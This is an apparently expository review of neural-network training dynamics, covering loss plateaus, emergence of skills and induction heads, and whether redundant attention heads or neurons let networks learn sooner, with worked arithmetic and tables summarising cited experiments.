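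A signal can be weak because the skill is rare in the training data. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with a separate pair of weights for each skill. Each skill was a sparse parity task that depended on a different set of bits, and some skills were much more common than others. In the model, a skill that occurs a third as often takes three times as long to learn. Skills therefore emerge one after another, although each follows the same S-shaped curve.

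The model in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* starts with each skill built in and only has to learn how strongly to use it, whereas a real network has to discover the skill first. To account for this, the researchers added one constant, fitted to a network trained on a single skill, that made learning in the model 22 times slower. The corrected model predicted when a two-layer network would acquire each of five skills. The network took longer than predicted to perfect them because it used several neurons for each skill, and these learned at different speeds. The paper also reports that emergence times in a transformer rose with the rarity of the skill in the same way.

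### When several parts must be right at once

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. If any one of them is random, the other three are of little use, so each matrix gets a useful gradient only once the others are partly right.

The stall can be much longer if the two-weight model is extended to four. Suppose the output is the product of four equal weights, each starting at 0.1, and the target is 1. Each weight's rate of change depends on the product of the other three, so it starts at about 0.001, compared with about 0.1 when there are only two weights. The product of two weights gets halfway to the target in 2.3 time units, but the product of four takes about 50. Larger starting weights also help more when there are four. Starting at 0.2 instead shortens the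 wait from 2.3 units to 1.6 with two weights, and from about 50 to about 12 with four.

The parts of a real network are vectors and matrices rather than single numbers. In a space with 100 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a random vector has only a small component along the target direction. When two random vectors are trained to reproduce a rank-1 matrix (a column vector multiplied by a row vector), the loss first falls as the irrelevant parts of the vectors shrink. It then levels off while the small relevant parts grow, and falls again once they dominate.

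A matrix of rank k is a sum of k outer products of two vectors. A model with k pairs of vectors has k targets, so each vector has more chances to start near one of them. At full rank, the starting vectors together cover every direction, and training has a useful signal from the first step.

Small, informal simulations with 100-dimensional vectors only partly support this. With plain gradient descent, the plateau disappeared at rank 100 but was longer at rank 10 than at rank 1. It returned at rank 100 with Adam, the usual method for training transformers, which adjusts the size of each weight's steps to the recent size of its gradients. Under Adam, several vectors seemed to move towards the same target before some of them turned to others. Extra chances to start near a target may therefore not shorten the plateau under Adam, though a few runs can't establish that this competition caused it.

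### Learning where to attend

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found a similar feedback between attention and the rest of a network. In their task, the input is a sequence of T random tokens, each represented by d numbers, and the answer depends only on the last token. Their simplest model has a set of attention scores, which determine how much of each token gets through, and a weight matrix that turns the result into an answer. It learns in three stages:

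1. Attention starts out even, so the relevant token makes up only 1/T of what reaches the weight matrix. The matrix learns slowly from this diluted signal.
2. While the matrix is still useless, moving attention to the right token would not improve the answer, so the attention scores barely change.
3. Once the matrix is partly right, attention begins to shift. This strengthens the signal to the matrix, which in turn makes correct attention more valuable, and the loss drops.

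The researchers calculated that the time needed to leave the plateau is roughly proportional to √d × T/B, where B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the sequence. Simulations of the simple model agreed closely:

plateau length = 1.51 × T^0.99 × B^−0.99 × d^0.49

Doubling the length of the sequence almost doubles the plateau, and doubling the number of repeats almost halves it. Both effects occur because the relevant token's share of attention at the start of training is B/T, the number of repeats divided by the sequence length.

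These lengths are in the continuous time of the equations. Zucchet and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with Adam and measured the plateau in training steps. Its length was proportional to T^0.80 × B^−0.80 × d^1.29. Doubling the sequence length T made the plateau about 74% longer. Doubling d made it 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.4 times in the simple model. The theory correctly predicted which changes would lengthen the plateau, but not by how much.

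The training method also affected how long the plateau lasted. On the hardest versions of the task, a one-layer transformer left the plateau almost 100 times sooner with Adam than with plain gradient descent, when the learning rate was tuned by hand for each. A difference that large could hide the effects of many changes to the network itself.

### Why repeated data shortens the wait

Repeating the relevant token within a sequence helps directly. If the token appears four times, even attention already gives it four times the weight.

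Repetition across sequences works less directly. Zucchet and colleagues used the same relevant token in a share p of the training sequences. The weight matrix quickly learned to handle that token, which was enough to make correct attention useful. Attention therefore shifted to the relevant token earlier in training, which gave the matrix a stronger signal for learning to handle all the other tokens. The plateau was shorter even on test data without repetition. By their formula, the plateau is about 1.8 times shorter when d = 64 and p = 0.2.

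The same benefit appeared in a task that transformers usually solve with an induction head. The network reads a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must produce the matching value. On test sequences without repetition, the ability appeared up to four times sooner when training sequences repeated the relevant key, and up to twice as soon when some keys were more common across the whole training set.

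Too much repetition can slow learning. When a key appears several times in a sequence, the network can often succeed by choosing the most frequent value, a shortcut that fails on ordinary sequences. With heavy repetition, accuracy on ordinary sequences improved only late in training. Even in the simple model, where the shortcut doesn't exist, repetition across sequences eventually slowed learning. The same training data can therefore make an ability appear earlier if the threshold is low and later if it is high.

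### Long contexts and induction heads

In the key–value task, the number of steps needed to reach 5% accuracy rose as the number of pairs to the power of 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs required almost five times as many steps. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the network has to learn two attention patterns, one in each of two layers.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reached a similar result by proof. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer that reads N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to produce its label. For large N, the time until the induction head forms grows as N². Its three parts emerge in a fixed order:

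1. The output layer comes first. Untrained attention supplies an average of everything in the context, and this includes a small amount of the correct label. The signal is proportional to 1/N, so this part takes a time proportional to N.
2. Next, the second layer learns to attend to the right label. An untrained first layer copies only a faint trace of each item to the position of its label, which dilutes the signal a second time. The signal is now proportional to 1/N², and the time to N².
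3. The first layer learns last. It does so quickly, because the other two parts are now in place and every improvement in its attention lowers the loss.

The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the inputs do not overlap, that the question always concerns the last pair, and that training adjusts only three parameters, one for each part. The researchers also ran a version in which 19 parameters could change. Only the three that form an induction head grew large. Fixing the other 16 at zero made the head form slightly sooner. The extra parameters did not help here, but they were not spare copies of the parts that the task needed.

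*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) plots the loss of a similar model against the strengths of two attention patterns, one that finds the previous token and one that matches tokens. The loss is flat where both strengths are close to zero and drops sharply where both reach about 1, so strengthening only one pattern is not enough to produce the drop.

Muşat and colleagues suggest that repetition may help by bringing related items closer together, which effectively shortens the context. But removing context can also remove information. In some settings of the coloured-cell task used by Baherwani and colleagues, showing the model more earlier rows shortened the plateau up to a point, because they gave it more evidence about the rule. Beyond that point, the plateau grew again as the relevant cells became harder to find. Changing the number of colours or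 possible rules usually made no difference.

### Tests of what holds learning back

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention is the bottleneck by changing it during training. In their task of adding neighbouring numbers, the share of attention on the numbers needed for each answer was already rising between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. The network copied the first number correctly but otherwise mostly repeated the same output.

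They then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant. A factor of 10 from the first step made the network learn the task sooner, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it learn much later. They also gave a new network the attention weights and token representations of a trained one, froze them and trained the rest from scratch, which removed the plateau. Supplying the trained block of neurons, or the token representations without the attention weights, did not remove it.

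Both interventions require knowing the correct attention pattern in advance, so they aren't practical ways to speed up training. But they are strong evidence that the plateau in this task depends on attention, because changing attention changed the plateau and little else did.

The evidence from large language models is weaker. Gopalani and Hu found that Pythia and OLMo-2 also tend to repeat themselves early in training, and that their internal representations of different tokens are almost parallel at that stage. In OLMo-2, the average similarity between these representations (1 means exactly parallel) fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not alter attention in these models, so the cause could be different.

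Some plateaus have other causes. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) tested seven explanations for a plateau in one task and ruled out six; the test of the seventh was inconclusive. One of the rejected explanations was that the network needs random disturbances to get over a barrier. Noisier training made the plateau longer, by a factor of 3.6 when the noise came from the learning rate. A two-layer linear network never left the plateau. Its layers multiply together, as u and v do in the two-weight model, so feedback between layers cannot by itself explain how ordinary networks leave the plateau.

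### What could shorten a plateau

One way to shorten the stall may be to start from better weights. Saxe and colleagues found that deep linear networks learned faster from pretrained weights than from random ones. Pruning a network could have a similar effect if it keeps a favourable set of initial weights.

If a network has several heads or neurons that could each become the part that the task needs, the plateau may last only until the first of them does. But this redundancy is not guaranteed to shorten it, and Zucchet and colleagues measured slightly longer plateaus in transformers with more heads, though they did not retune the learning rate for each size.

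Repeated tokens or more frequent examples of a skill can strengthen the signal. Distillation could also strengthen it if the teacher's probabilities contain information about a pattern that would take longer to learn from the correct answers alone.

Finally, the pattern itself can be easier to learn. Zucchet and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with Adam on sequences where the relevant token either moved around or always stayed in the same place. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 50% longer when the token moved and 22% longer when it stayed in place.

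## How spare heads and neurons speed up the search

A redundant network may learn sooner because each head or neuron is a separate attempt with its own random starting weights, and the ability appears as soon as one attempt succeeds.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose each head has a probability p of learning the right pattern within a certain number of steps, and no head affects another. All n heads fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

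1 − (1 − p)^n

If each head has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one succeeds is 57% with eight heads and 97% with 32.

The same reasoning gives the waiting time. Suppose a head that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding at every step. If a head takes m steps on average, the chance that it has not succeeded after t steps is e^(−t/m). The chance that none of n heads has succeeded is this number raised to the nth power, or e^(−nt/m). This is the formula for a single head that takes m/n steps on average, so the first of n heads succeeds after m/n steps on average.

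If one head takes 40,000 steps on average, the fastest of eight takes 5,000 on average. Adding a second head saves 20,000 steps, adding six more saves another 15,000, and adding a further 24 saves only 3,750.

Under these assumptions, spare heads reduce the number of training steps but not the total computation for the heads. Training eight heads for 5,000 steps takes the same 40,000 head-steps as training one head for 40,000 steps. A real network could still save computation, because its other parts would run for fewer steps.

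### What reduces the gain

The assumption of a constant chance of success is doubtful because the loss can stay flat while the weights grow steadily. In the two-weight model of a plateau, the starting weights determine the waiting time exactly, and starting ten times closer to the target shortens the wait only from 4.6 time units to about 3.5. If the best of 32 heads starts ten times closer than a typical head, the network learns about 25% sooner, which is much less than the 32-fold gain given by the formula m/n.

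Several heads may also depend on the same earlier change. An induction head in the second layer can't find the right position until a first-layer head has begun to mark it. If this takes 10,000 of the 40,000 steps, the average wait with n second-layer heads is 10,000 + 30,000/n steps, so adding more of them can't reduce the wait below 10,000.

Finally, the heads in a network may succeed or fail together. Suppose an unsuitable learning rate blocks every head in half of all networks, and each head in the other half has a 20% chance of succeeding. A single head then succeeds 10% of the time overall, but adding heads cannot raise the chance that at least one succeeds above 50%.

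The table compares these invented cases. The success columns are based on a fixed number of steps, and the waiting columns on an assumed average wait of 40,000 steps for one head.

| Heads | Success, independent heads | Success, half of networks blocked | Average wait, independent heads | Average wait, 10,000 shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 20,000 | 25,000 |
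| 8 | 57% | 42% | 5,000 | 13,750 |
| 32 | 97% | 50% | 1,250 | about 10,900 |

Neurons in the same network can end up with very similar solutions. Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, trained small networks to output the square of a number. The neurons formed mirror-image pairs, and in networks of up to 50 neurons, almost every pair could approximate the function alone. But the 5, 15 and 25 pairs in networks of 10, 30 and 50 neurons made such similar errors that they seemed to amount to only one, two and three independent solutions. If each independent attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of 25 would succeed 93% of the time, but at least one of three only 27% of the time.

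That comparison is imprecise because pairs that end up alike may have learned at different times. Liu and Tegmark have also added a note calling the paper's theory questionable, though they stand by its experiments.

### Eight heads, trained together and alone

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of spare heads directly by training the same two-layer transformer with and without them. The full network had eight heads in each layer and no blocks of neurons. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The two labels were drawn at random from a set of five for every input, so the network could not memorise each character's label. It had to find the character earlier in the input and copy the label after it, which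 is what an induction head does.

The loss first plateaued, with the network right about half the time. It had learned to pick one of the two labels in the input but not to tell which was correct. Then the loss fell quickly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

Several second-layer heads became induction heads, and Head 3 was the strongest. When Singh and colleagues switched off the other seven heads after training, the network still gave about 98% correct answers. It did equally well when they switched off only Head 3. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. The trained network was therefore redundant, although its training had not specifically encouraged redundancy.

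The researchers then retrained the network eight more times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active from the first step. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, but the phase change always came later than in the full network, and the delay differed from head to head. Head 3 was the fastest alone, and it had also been the first to emerge when all eight heads trained together.

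This is good evidence that spare heads can make an ability appear earlier, because the researchers changed only the number of active heads. It is weaker evidence that the heads search independently. If they did, the full network would learn at the same time as its fastest head does alone, but it learned sooner.

Another result counts against independence. Singh and colleagues trained Head 3 with each of the other seven heads, one pair at a time, and the loss curves came close to that of the full network. If the heads were independent attempts, adding a slow one to a fast one should make little difference, because the slow one would hardly ever finish first. The second head must have helped in some other way.

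Head 1 was the second head to emerge in the full network and became the second strongest, but it was the third slowest to learn when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 may have made Head 1 easier to learn. Across five sets of starting weights, heads that learned faster alone still tended to become the stronger ones, but this correlation was weaker than the one between a head's strength and its accuracy.

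Later heads might specialise in the mistakes that earlier ones leave behind, but tests of this gave mixed results. Head 3 on its own failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If Head 2 had specialised in those sequences, it should have done better on them than its overall accuracy of 75%, but it appeared to do worse, which suggests that the sequences were harder. However, Head 3 made relatively more errors when copying two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two.

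### Shared parts and the cost of spare heads

All eight second-layer heads relied on the same first layer, so they shared some of the same delay. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues supplied Head 3 with perfect information about the previous token from the start of training, and the phase change took well under half as long. Part of this speedup may have come from the way they supplied the information, which also made it easier for the second layer to read.

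Spare heads in the first layer seemed to matter less. Three first-layer heads normally learned to attend to the previous token. Giving one or several heads this attention pattern from the start changed the timing only slightly. Forcing it on all eight slowed learning severely, possibly because some of those heads would otherwise help copy the label.

The experiment shows less clearly whether spare heads save computation. A network built with only one second-layer head would have nine heads instead of sixteen. If the computation per step were proportional to the number of heads, the smaller network would use less overall unless it needed at least 1.8 times as many steps. Singh and colleagues describe the slowdown from using one head as slight, so the spare heads may have saved steps without saving computation. But the single-head runs differed in speed, and someone building a one-head network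 can't know in advance whether its head will learn quickly.

### Lucky neurons in wide networks

Learning sparse parity is almost literally a search. If three of 200 switches control the lamp, there are 1,313,400 possible sets of three. Looking at only one or two of the right switches gives no hint.

Edelman and colleagues proved that a network trained by slightly noisy gradient descent can't reliably solve this problem if it is short of weights, training steps, examples and luck all at once. More of one can make up for less of another. They then showed how a wider network can learn from fewer examples.

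In their proof, each neuron starts with equal weights on s randomly chosen switches and zero weight on the rest. If k of the n switches control the lamp, a neuron has roughly a (s/n)^k chance of being lucky, meaning that its s switches include all k relevant ones. A lucky neuron can pick out the relevant switches from far fewer examples because it has fewer irrelevant ones to rule out. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^(k−1), compared with n^(k−1) for a neuron that starts with weights on every switch.

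Suppose four switches control the lamp, and each neuron starts with half as many switches as before. In this theory, lucky neurons become about 16 times rarer, so the network must be 16 times as wide to contain one. The wider network needs only an eighth as many examples, but it uses twice as much computation, because the number of passes through the data stays about the same and computation is proportional to neurons multiplied by examples.

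Edelman and colleagues also trained about 200,000 networks with standard methods. The networks had 10 to 100,000 neurons, and the training sets had 100 to a million examples. Three or four of the 50 to 300 switches controlled the lamp. They trained 50 networks at each setting and counted a run as successful if its error on new examples fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

Wider networks succeeded at least as often as narrower ones in every setting, apart from small differences that chance could explain. With some training sets, all of the wide networks succeeded and none of the narrow ones did. Wider networks also needed fewer steps. Adding training examples did not always help. In some settings, the success rate rose, fell and rose again as the training set grew. Edelman and colleagues could not explain this pattern, which disappeared in the wider networks.

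The advantage of width in this experiment is hard to judge for two reasons. Edelman and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings for fast learning in a network of 10,000 neurons, then used them at every width, so narrow networks might have done better with settings chosen for them. A network with 100,000 neurons also does about 10,000 times as much arithmetic per example as one with ten, which can outweigh a large reduction in the number of steps.

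### Do the starting weights matter?

If each neuron is another attempt at the search, better starting weights should help even when the number of neurons stays the same. Edelman and colleagues compared ordinary random weights with starting each neuron with weights on just two switches. Wide networks that started with two switches per neuron succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and steps. Two was the best number, but the researchers don't fully understand why.

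They also tested the starting weights of individual neurons. They trained a network of 100 neurons, with an unlimited supply of new examples, on a problem with 50 switches, five of which controlled the lamp. Each neuron started with weights on two switches. After training, they kept the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their original starting values and trained them without the other 95. They repeated this with different random orders of the examples. The small network started with a high error but improved quickly, unlike most networks of the same size with new random weights.

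The slow networks were just as small as the fast one, so size doesn't explain the difference in speed. The fast network's five neurons had unusually good starting weights, in keeping with the lottery ticket hypothesis. But identifying those neurons required training all 100 first, so the method doesn't shorten the first run.

The chance that both of a neuron's two starting switches are relevant is 10/1,225, or about 0.8%. A network of 100 neurons would contain at least one such neuron about 56% of the time and would almost never contain five. Some of the five neurons therefore almost certainly started with at most one relevant switch, which suggests that a neuron can have a useful start without two. A network of 1,000 neurons would have about eight neurons with two relevant switches on average and would almost always have at least one.

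Width also helped on tasks other than sparse parity. Edelman and colleagues trained networks on 16 real data sets, covering subjects such as credit, medicine and physics, and wider networks nearly always had lower error when examples were scarce. They call this work preliminary. They measured the final error, so the results don't show whether the wider networks learned earlier.

### More heads or larger heads

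Sparse parity also appears in one of the attention tasks used by Baherwani and colleagues. In this "linear map" task, a transformer reads 16 bits and then predicts another 16. Each output bit shows whether three particular input bits have an odd or even sum. The network has to find the right three for each output, so it effectively solves 16 small parity problems. Its loss drops suddenly each time it learns to predict another output bit.

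They compared this with their coloured-cell task, in which a rule determines each new cell's colour from a cell in the previous row and that cell's two neighbours. The network must attend to the right three cells and infer from the earlier rows which of many possible rules applies.

In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the size of each head at 4, 8 or 16 numbers and added more heads. The final loss fell on both tasks at all three sizes. But adding heads of a fixed size also makes the network wider, which adds weights, so these experiments can't separate the effect of more heads from the effect of more weights.

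The experiments at a fixed width of 128 do separate them. They ranged from one head of 128 numbers to 128 heads of one number each, with the same number of attention weights throughout. The results differed between the tasks:

- On the linear map, the network with 128 one-number heads still learned the task quickly.
- On the coloured cells, that network learned much more slowly than networks with fewer, larger heads, and its final loss was slightly higher.

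For both tasks, the best arrangement had many small heads, but the minimum head size was larger for the coloured cells. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that very small heads can't hold enough information about the rule. In the arithmetic above, dividing a fixed width among more heads increases n but may lower p. If the heads become too small for the task, p is zero and adding more won't help.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier learning seen in larger Pythia models, because those models differ in more than their number of heads. Still, the researchers only hypothesize that the heads search independently. They did not measure how long each head would take alone or whether one head's progress affected another's. Extra heads could also help by giving the network more room to represent the finished solution.

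Their own observations fit poorly with a search by single heads. When a one-layer network learned one of the output bits, two of its eight heads changed at the same time. Both had spread their attention almost evenly at first, and by step 3,000 they had jointly learned the pattern for that bit, so the successful attempt was a pair of heads. Eight heads form 28 possible pairs and 16 form 120, so the number of attempts could grow faster than the number of heads. But the pairs overlap, so the formula for independent attempts would no longer apply.

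The position of the extra heads matters too. Baherwani and colleagues deepened some linear-map networks, keeping eight heads in every layer. Those with eight or twelve layers (64 or 96 heads) failed to solve the task within 10,000 steps, although a one-layer network with eight heads solved it reliably. Heads in later layers receive inputs that earlier heads have altered, which the researchers suspect makes a single sparse pattern harder to learn. Depth did help with the coloured cells when there were many possible rules.

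More heads in the same layer don't always help either, as the slightly longer plateaus in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues suggest.

### Circuits that help or hinder each other

A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out one job, such as the two heads of an induction mechanism. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, any two of the three heads can form an induction circuit. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used this network to study which of the three possible circuits forms.

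If each circuit developed independently, the one whose own connections start out strongest should form first. Musat and colleagues varied the starting strength of two connections, the one from the first head to the second and the one from the second head to the third. The rule correctly described only one of the three circuits:

| Circuit that formed | Starting connections that favoured it | Does the rule fit? |
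|---|---|---|
| Heads 2 and 3 | Strong 2–3 | Yes |
| Heads 1 and 3 | Strong 1–2, which this circuit does not use | No |
| Heads 1 and 2 | Strong 1–2 and strong 2–3, although it uses only the first | No |

The starting weights determined the result, but only through interactions between circuits. Musat and colleagues suggest an explanation. The circuit of heads 1 and 2 and the circuit of heads 1 and 3 both need head 1 to attend to the previous token, so progress in one helps the other. The circuit of heads 2 and 3 needs those heads for different jobs, which interferes with both other circuits. A strong connection between heads 2 and 3 may therefore hold back the circuit of heads 1 and 3 and allow the circuit of heads 1 and 2 to develop. Curves from 12 training runs appear to support this account.

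The experiment used a simplified transformer and varied only two starting strengths. It compared which circuit formed, not how soon, so it doesn't show whether the ability appeared earlier with three possible circuits than with one. It does show that attempts sharing the same heads can block each other. When they do, the formula for independent attempts would overstate the gain.

A circuit can also form later because the network learns a different kind of solution first. Suppose "Alan" is usually followed by "Turing", but in some texts by another surname. A network can memorise the usual surname, or it can use an induction head to find the surname used earlier in the text. In a two-layer transformer, Musat and colleagues found that memorisation came first. Once the network could answer the usual cases from memory, those cases no longer gave the induction head a useful training signal.

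They calculated the share of the signal that remains:

f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v

Here f_r is the share of questions about rare words, which the network can't memorise, and f_v is the share of common-word questions where the usual answer is wrong. If these shares are 10% and 20%, the induction head receives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 of the gradient it would receive without memorisation, so it forms later. The formula assumes a large vocabulary and complete memorisation of the usual answers. It describes the size of the gradient, so Adam's adaptive step sizes could offset some of the delay.

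Musat and colleagues also checked whether the network's other parameters affected the timing. After every training step, they undid all changes except those to four quantities, three that make up the induction circuit and one that stores the memorised answers. This restricted network learned at nearly the same pace as the full one. The full network had only two layers with one head each, which left room for just one induction circuit, so its extra parameters didn't give it a second chance to form one.

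## How duplicated units add up

Duplicated units can also help by combining their outputs. Each copy may do a little of the job, and together they can produce a useful answer before any single copy could. This might explain why, in experiments by Singh and colleagues, two attention heads learned sooner together than the faster one did alone.

### Copies in the two-weight model

Take the model of a plateau in which two weights, u and v, multiply to give an output with target a. Put n copies of it side by side and add their outputs:

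S = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The loss is (a − S)²/2, so every copy responds to the same error, a − S. If the two weights in each copy start out equal and positive, the product sᵢ = uᵢvᵢ of each copy changes at the rate

dsᵢ/dt = 2sᵢ(a − S)

Adding these up for all the copies gives

dS/dt = 2S(a − S)

This is the equation for a single copy, but the total now starts at n × s₀ instead of s₀. It reaches half its target at time

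t = ln((a − ns₀)/(ns₀)) / (2a)

When the starting weights are small, n copies shorten the wait by about ln(n)/(2a). With a = 1 and s₀ = 0.0001, eight copies shorten it from 4.6 time units to 3.6, and each doubling of the number of copies cuts about 0.35 units. However, running eight copies for 3.6 units takes about six times as much computation as running one for 4.6.

The copies can differ in strength. They all grow by the same percentage at any moment, so a copy that supplies 5% of the total at the start still supplies 5% at the end.

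Attention heads are less likely to benefit in this way, because their four weight matrices must work together. If each copy is a product of four weights that start at 0.1, eight copies shorten the wait only from 49.7 time units to 49.2. Such a product grows by a smaller percentage when it is small, so each copy grows almost as slowly as it would alone, and adding up eight tiny outputs hardly helps. If one of the eight starts with weights of 0.2, the wait falls to about 12 units and the others barely matter. Redundancy then helps mainly by making it more likely that one copy starts with larger weights.

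Copies can shorten the wait much more if they share a part. Suppose all the copies use the same u but each has its own v, much as the heads in a second layer all rely on the same first layer. Every copy then helps to train u, and a better u helps every copy. If all the weights start at 0.01, the wait falls from 4.6 units to 3.0 with two copies and 1.2 with eight. This could be how a slow head helped a fast one in the experiments with pairs of heads, although Singh and colleagues did not test it. Some of the gain comes just from the weights moving faster, since a single pair of weights trained at 2.8 times the learning rate would take 1.6 units.

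### The effect of scaling

Eight separate copies help only because their total starts larger. A single pair of weights would do just as well if each weight started 2.8 times larger. Whether copies help therefore depends on how the researcher sets the starting weights and the learning rate when widening the network.

| Eight copies of the two-weight model | Wait (one copy: 4.6) |
|---|---|
| Outputs added, starting weights unchanged | 3.6 |
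| Outputs added, only v divided by √8 at the start | 4.0 |
| Outputs added, both weights divided by √8 at the start | 4.6 |
| Outputs averaged, learning rate unchanged | 36.8 |
| Outputs averaged, learning rate multiplied by 8 | 4.6 |

Dividing both starting weights by √8 makes each product eight times smaller, which restores the original total and removes the gain. Averaging the outputs makes each copy's effect on the loss eight times weaker, so plain gradient descent moves every weight eight times more slowly.

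The row in which only v shrinks resembles common practice. A method called He initialization makes the variance of a neuron's starting weights inversely proportional to the number of neurons in the layer before it, so widening a hidden layer shrinks the weights that lead out of it but not the ones that lead in.

Eight copies save more time under an idealised version of Adam than under plain gradient descent, where they save less than a quarter of the wait. In this version, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, however small its gradient. With a step of 0.01 and starting weights of 0.01, one copy gets halfway to the target in about 70 steps, and eight copies with summed outputs get there in about 24. Averaging the outputs instead would shrink the gradients, but the weights would move just as fast.

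*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) notes that the best settings generally shift as a network gets wider. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules meant to prevent this. According to *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), the initial variance of a network's weights should stay the same at every width n for input weights, be proportional to 1/n for hidden weights, and be proportional to 1/n² for output weights. Under Adam, the learning rate must also be proportional to 1/n. These rules keep the best settings stable, but they do not guarantee that an ability emerges at the same training step at every width.

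A theorem in *μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact copies need not change learning at all. For plain gradient descent and a network with one hidden layer, the procedure is:

1. Replace each hidden neuron with k identical copies.
2. Divide the weights that lead out of the copies by k, so the network's output stays the same.
3. Multiply the learning rate of the incoming weights by k and divide that of the outgoing weights by k.

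If both networks then see the same data in the same order, they compute the same function at every training step, so the wide network reaches every threshold at the same step as the narrow one, even though it has k times as many neurons. Ma and colleagues extend the theorem to Adam and to most standard architectures, with different rules for the learning rates.

Exact copies of a hidden unit also stay identical throughout training. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning internal representations by error propagation*, explained that hidden units with equal weights receive equal error signals, so they started their networks with small random weights. Researchers who build a large network by copying the units of a trained small one also need some randomness to make the copies differ. Ma and colleagues add noise to the copied weights so that the larger network can use its extra capacity,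 and *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) also uses a little noise to avoid identical copies.

Near-copies of a unit can form during training without being deliberately created, but perhaps too late to help a network first learn a task. *Redundant Representations Help Generalization in Wide Neural Networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2022) examined the last hidden layer of image-recognition networks. In wide enough layers, the neurons split into groups that carried the same information apart from independent noise. These groups appeared only when the networks were trained with regularization (methods that discourage overfitting) and only when the training error was zero. They therefore cannot explain why a wide network learned its training examples sooner, though they could affect its performance on unseen ones.

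### Early evidence from small networks

Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, measured how the number of hidden units affects learning time on a problem called XOR, in which the output must be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, a network with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations on average, and one with 32 needed about 120. For up to about 40 hidden units (H), the results followed the formula

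presentations = 280 − 33 log₂ H

Each doubling of the hidden units cut training by 33 presentations, just as each doubling of the copies cuts a fixed amount of time in the two-weight model. Only the shape of the curve matches, because Chauvin's units were not copies and XOR needs more than a single product. The widest network also used far more computation than the narrowest, because it had 16 times as many hidden units and still needed about half as many presentations.

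Chauvin got a larger effect from the learning rate. With eight hidden units, the average number of presentations fell from about 450 at a rate of 0.1 to about 68 at 0.75, and learning became unstable at higher rates. The 32-unit network at a rate of 0.25 was slower than an eight-unit network at 0.75.

In *Analysis of Neural Networks with Redundancy*, Izui and Pentland (1990) analyzed duplicated neurons mathematically and predicted that redundant networks would learn faster and be more accurate and more stable. They confirmed the predictions with one network trained on XOR and another that worked on the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

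A later theorem suggests that a smaller network could have had the same speed-up. If n identical neurons feed into another neuron through equal weights, the receiving neuron gets n times the input it would get from one. This has the same effect as making its activation function, which turns its input into an output, n times steeper. *The Interchangeability of Learning Rate and Gain in Backpropagation Neural Networks* (Thimm, Moerland and Fiesler, 1996) proved that doubling the steepness of a network's activation functions has exactly the same effect as doubling its starting weights and quadrupling its learning rate. The paper lists Izui and Pentland's work among the methods its result covers.

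### Five copies on a robot arm and on parity

In *Training redundant artificial neural networks*, Medler and Dawson (1994) tested redundancy on larger problems. Their redundant networks contained five copies of a small standard network. Each copy started with its own random weights, so the copies could learn different things. A decision unit added up their outputs using weights that also changed during training.

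In the first task, a simulated robot had to reach for an object. The network received the angles of the robot's two eyes and had to produce the angles of its shoulder and elbow. Medler and Dawson trained five standard and five redundant networks on 50 examples and measured the total squared error. After the same number of passes through the examples, the redundant networks usually had lower error.

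A sweep takes about five times as much computation in the redundant network, so Medler and Dawson also compared the two at equal computation:

| Standard network | Median error | Redundant network | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sweeps | 0.70 | 200 sweeps | 1.09 |
| 50,000 sweeps | 0.63 | 10,000 sweeps | 0.12 |

Early in training, the standard network was more accurate than the redundant one for the same amount of computation. The redundant network later overtook it because the standard network almost stopped improving. The standard network had only two hidden units, while the redundant one had ten and an extra layer of trainable weights. The redundant network may therefore have done better later because it could represent a better solution, rather than because it learned any given solution faster. Medler and Dawson acknowledge both differences and leave comparing networks with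 equal numbers of units to future work.

The second task was parity, in which the network must tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Every bit affects the answer, unlike in sparse parity. Medler and Dawson trained ten networks of each kind for up to 30,000 sweeps, using either ordinary units or bell-shaped units, which respond most strongly to a middle range of inputs. All the redundant networks solved the task.

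| Units and length of string | Standard networks that succeeded | Median sweeps, standard | Median sweeps, redundant | Redundant sweeps × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 bits | 8 of 10 | 2,599 | 623 | 3,115 |
| Ordinary, 5 bits | 2 of 10 | 6,943 | 717 | 3,585 |
| Ordinary, 7 bits | 0 of 10 | none | 1,237 | 6,185 |
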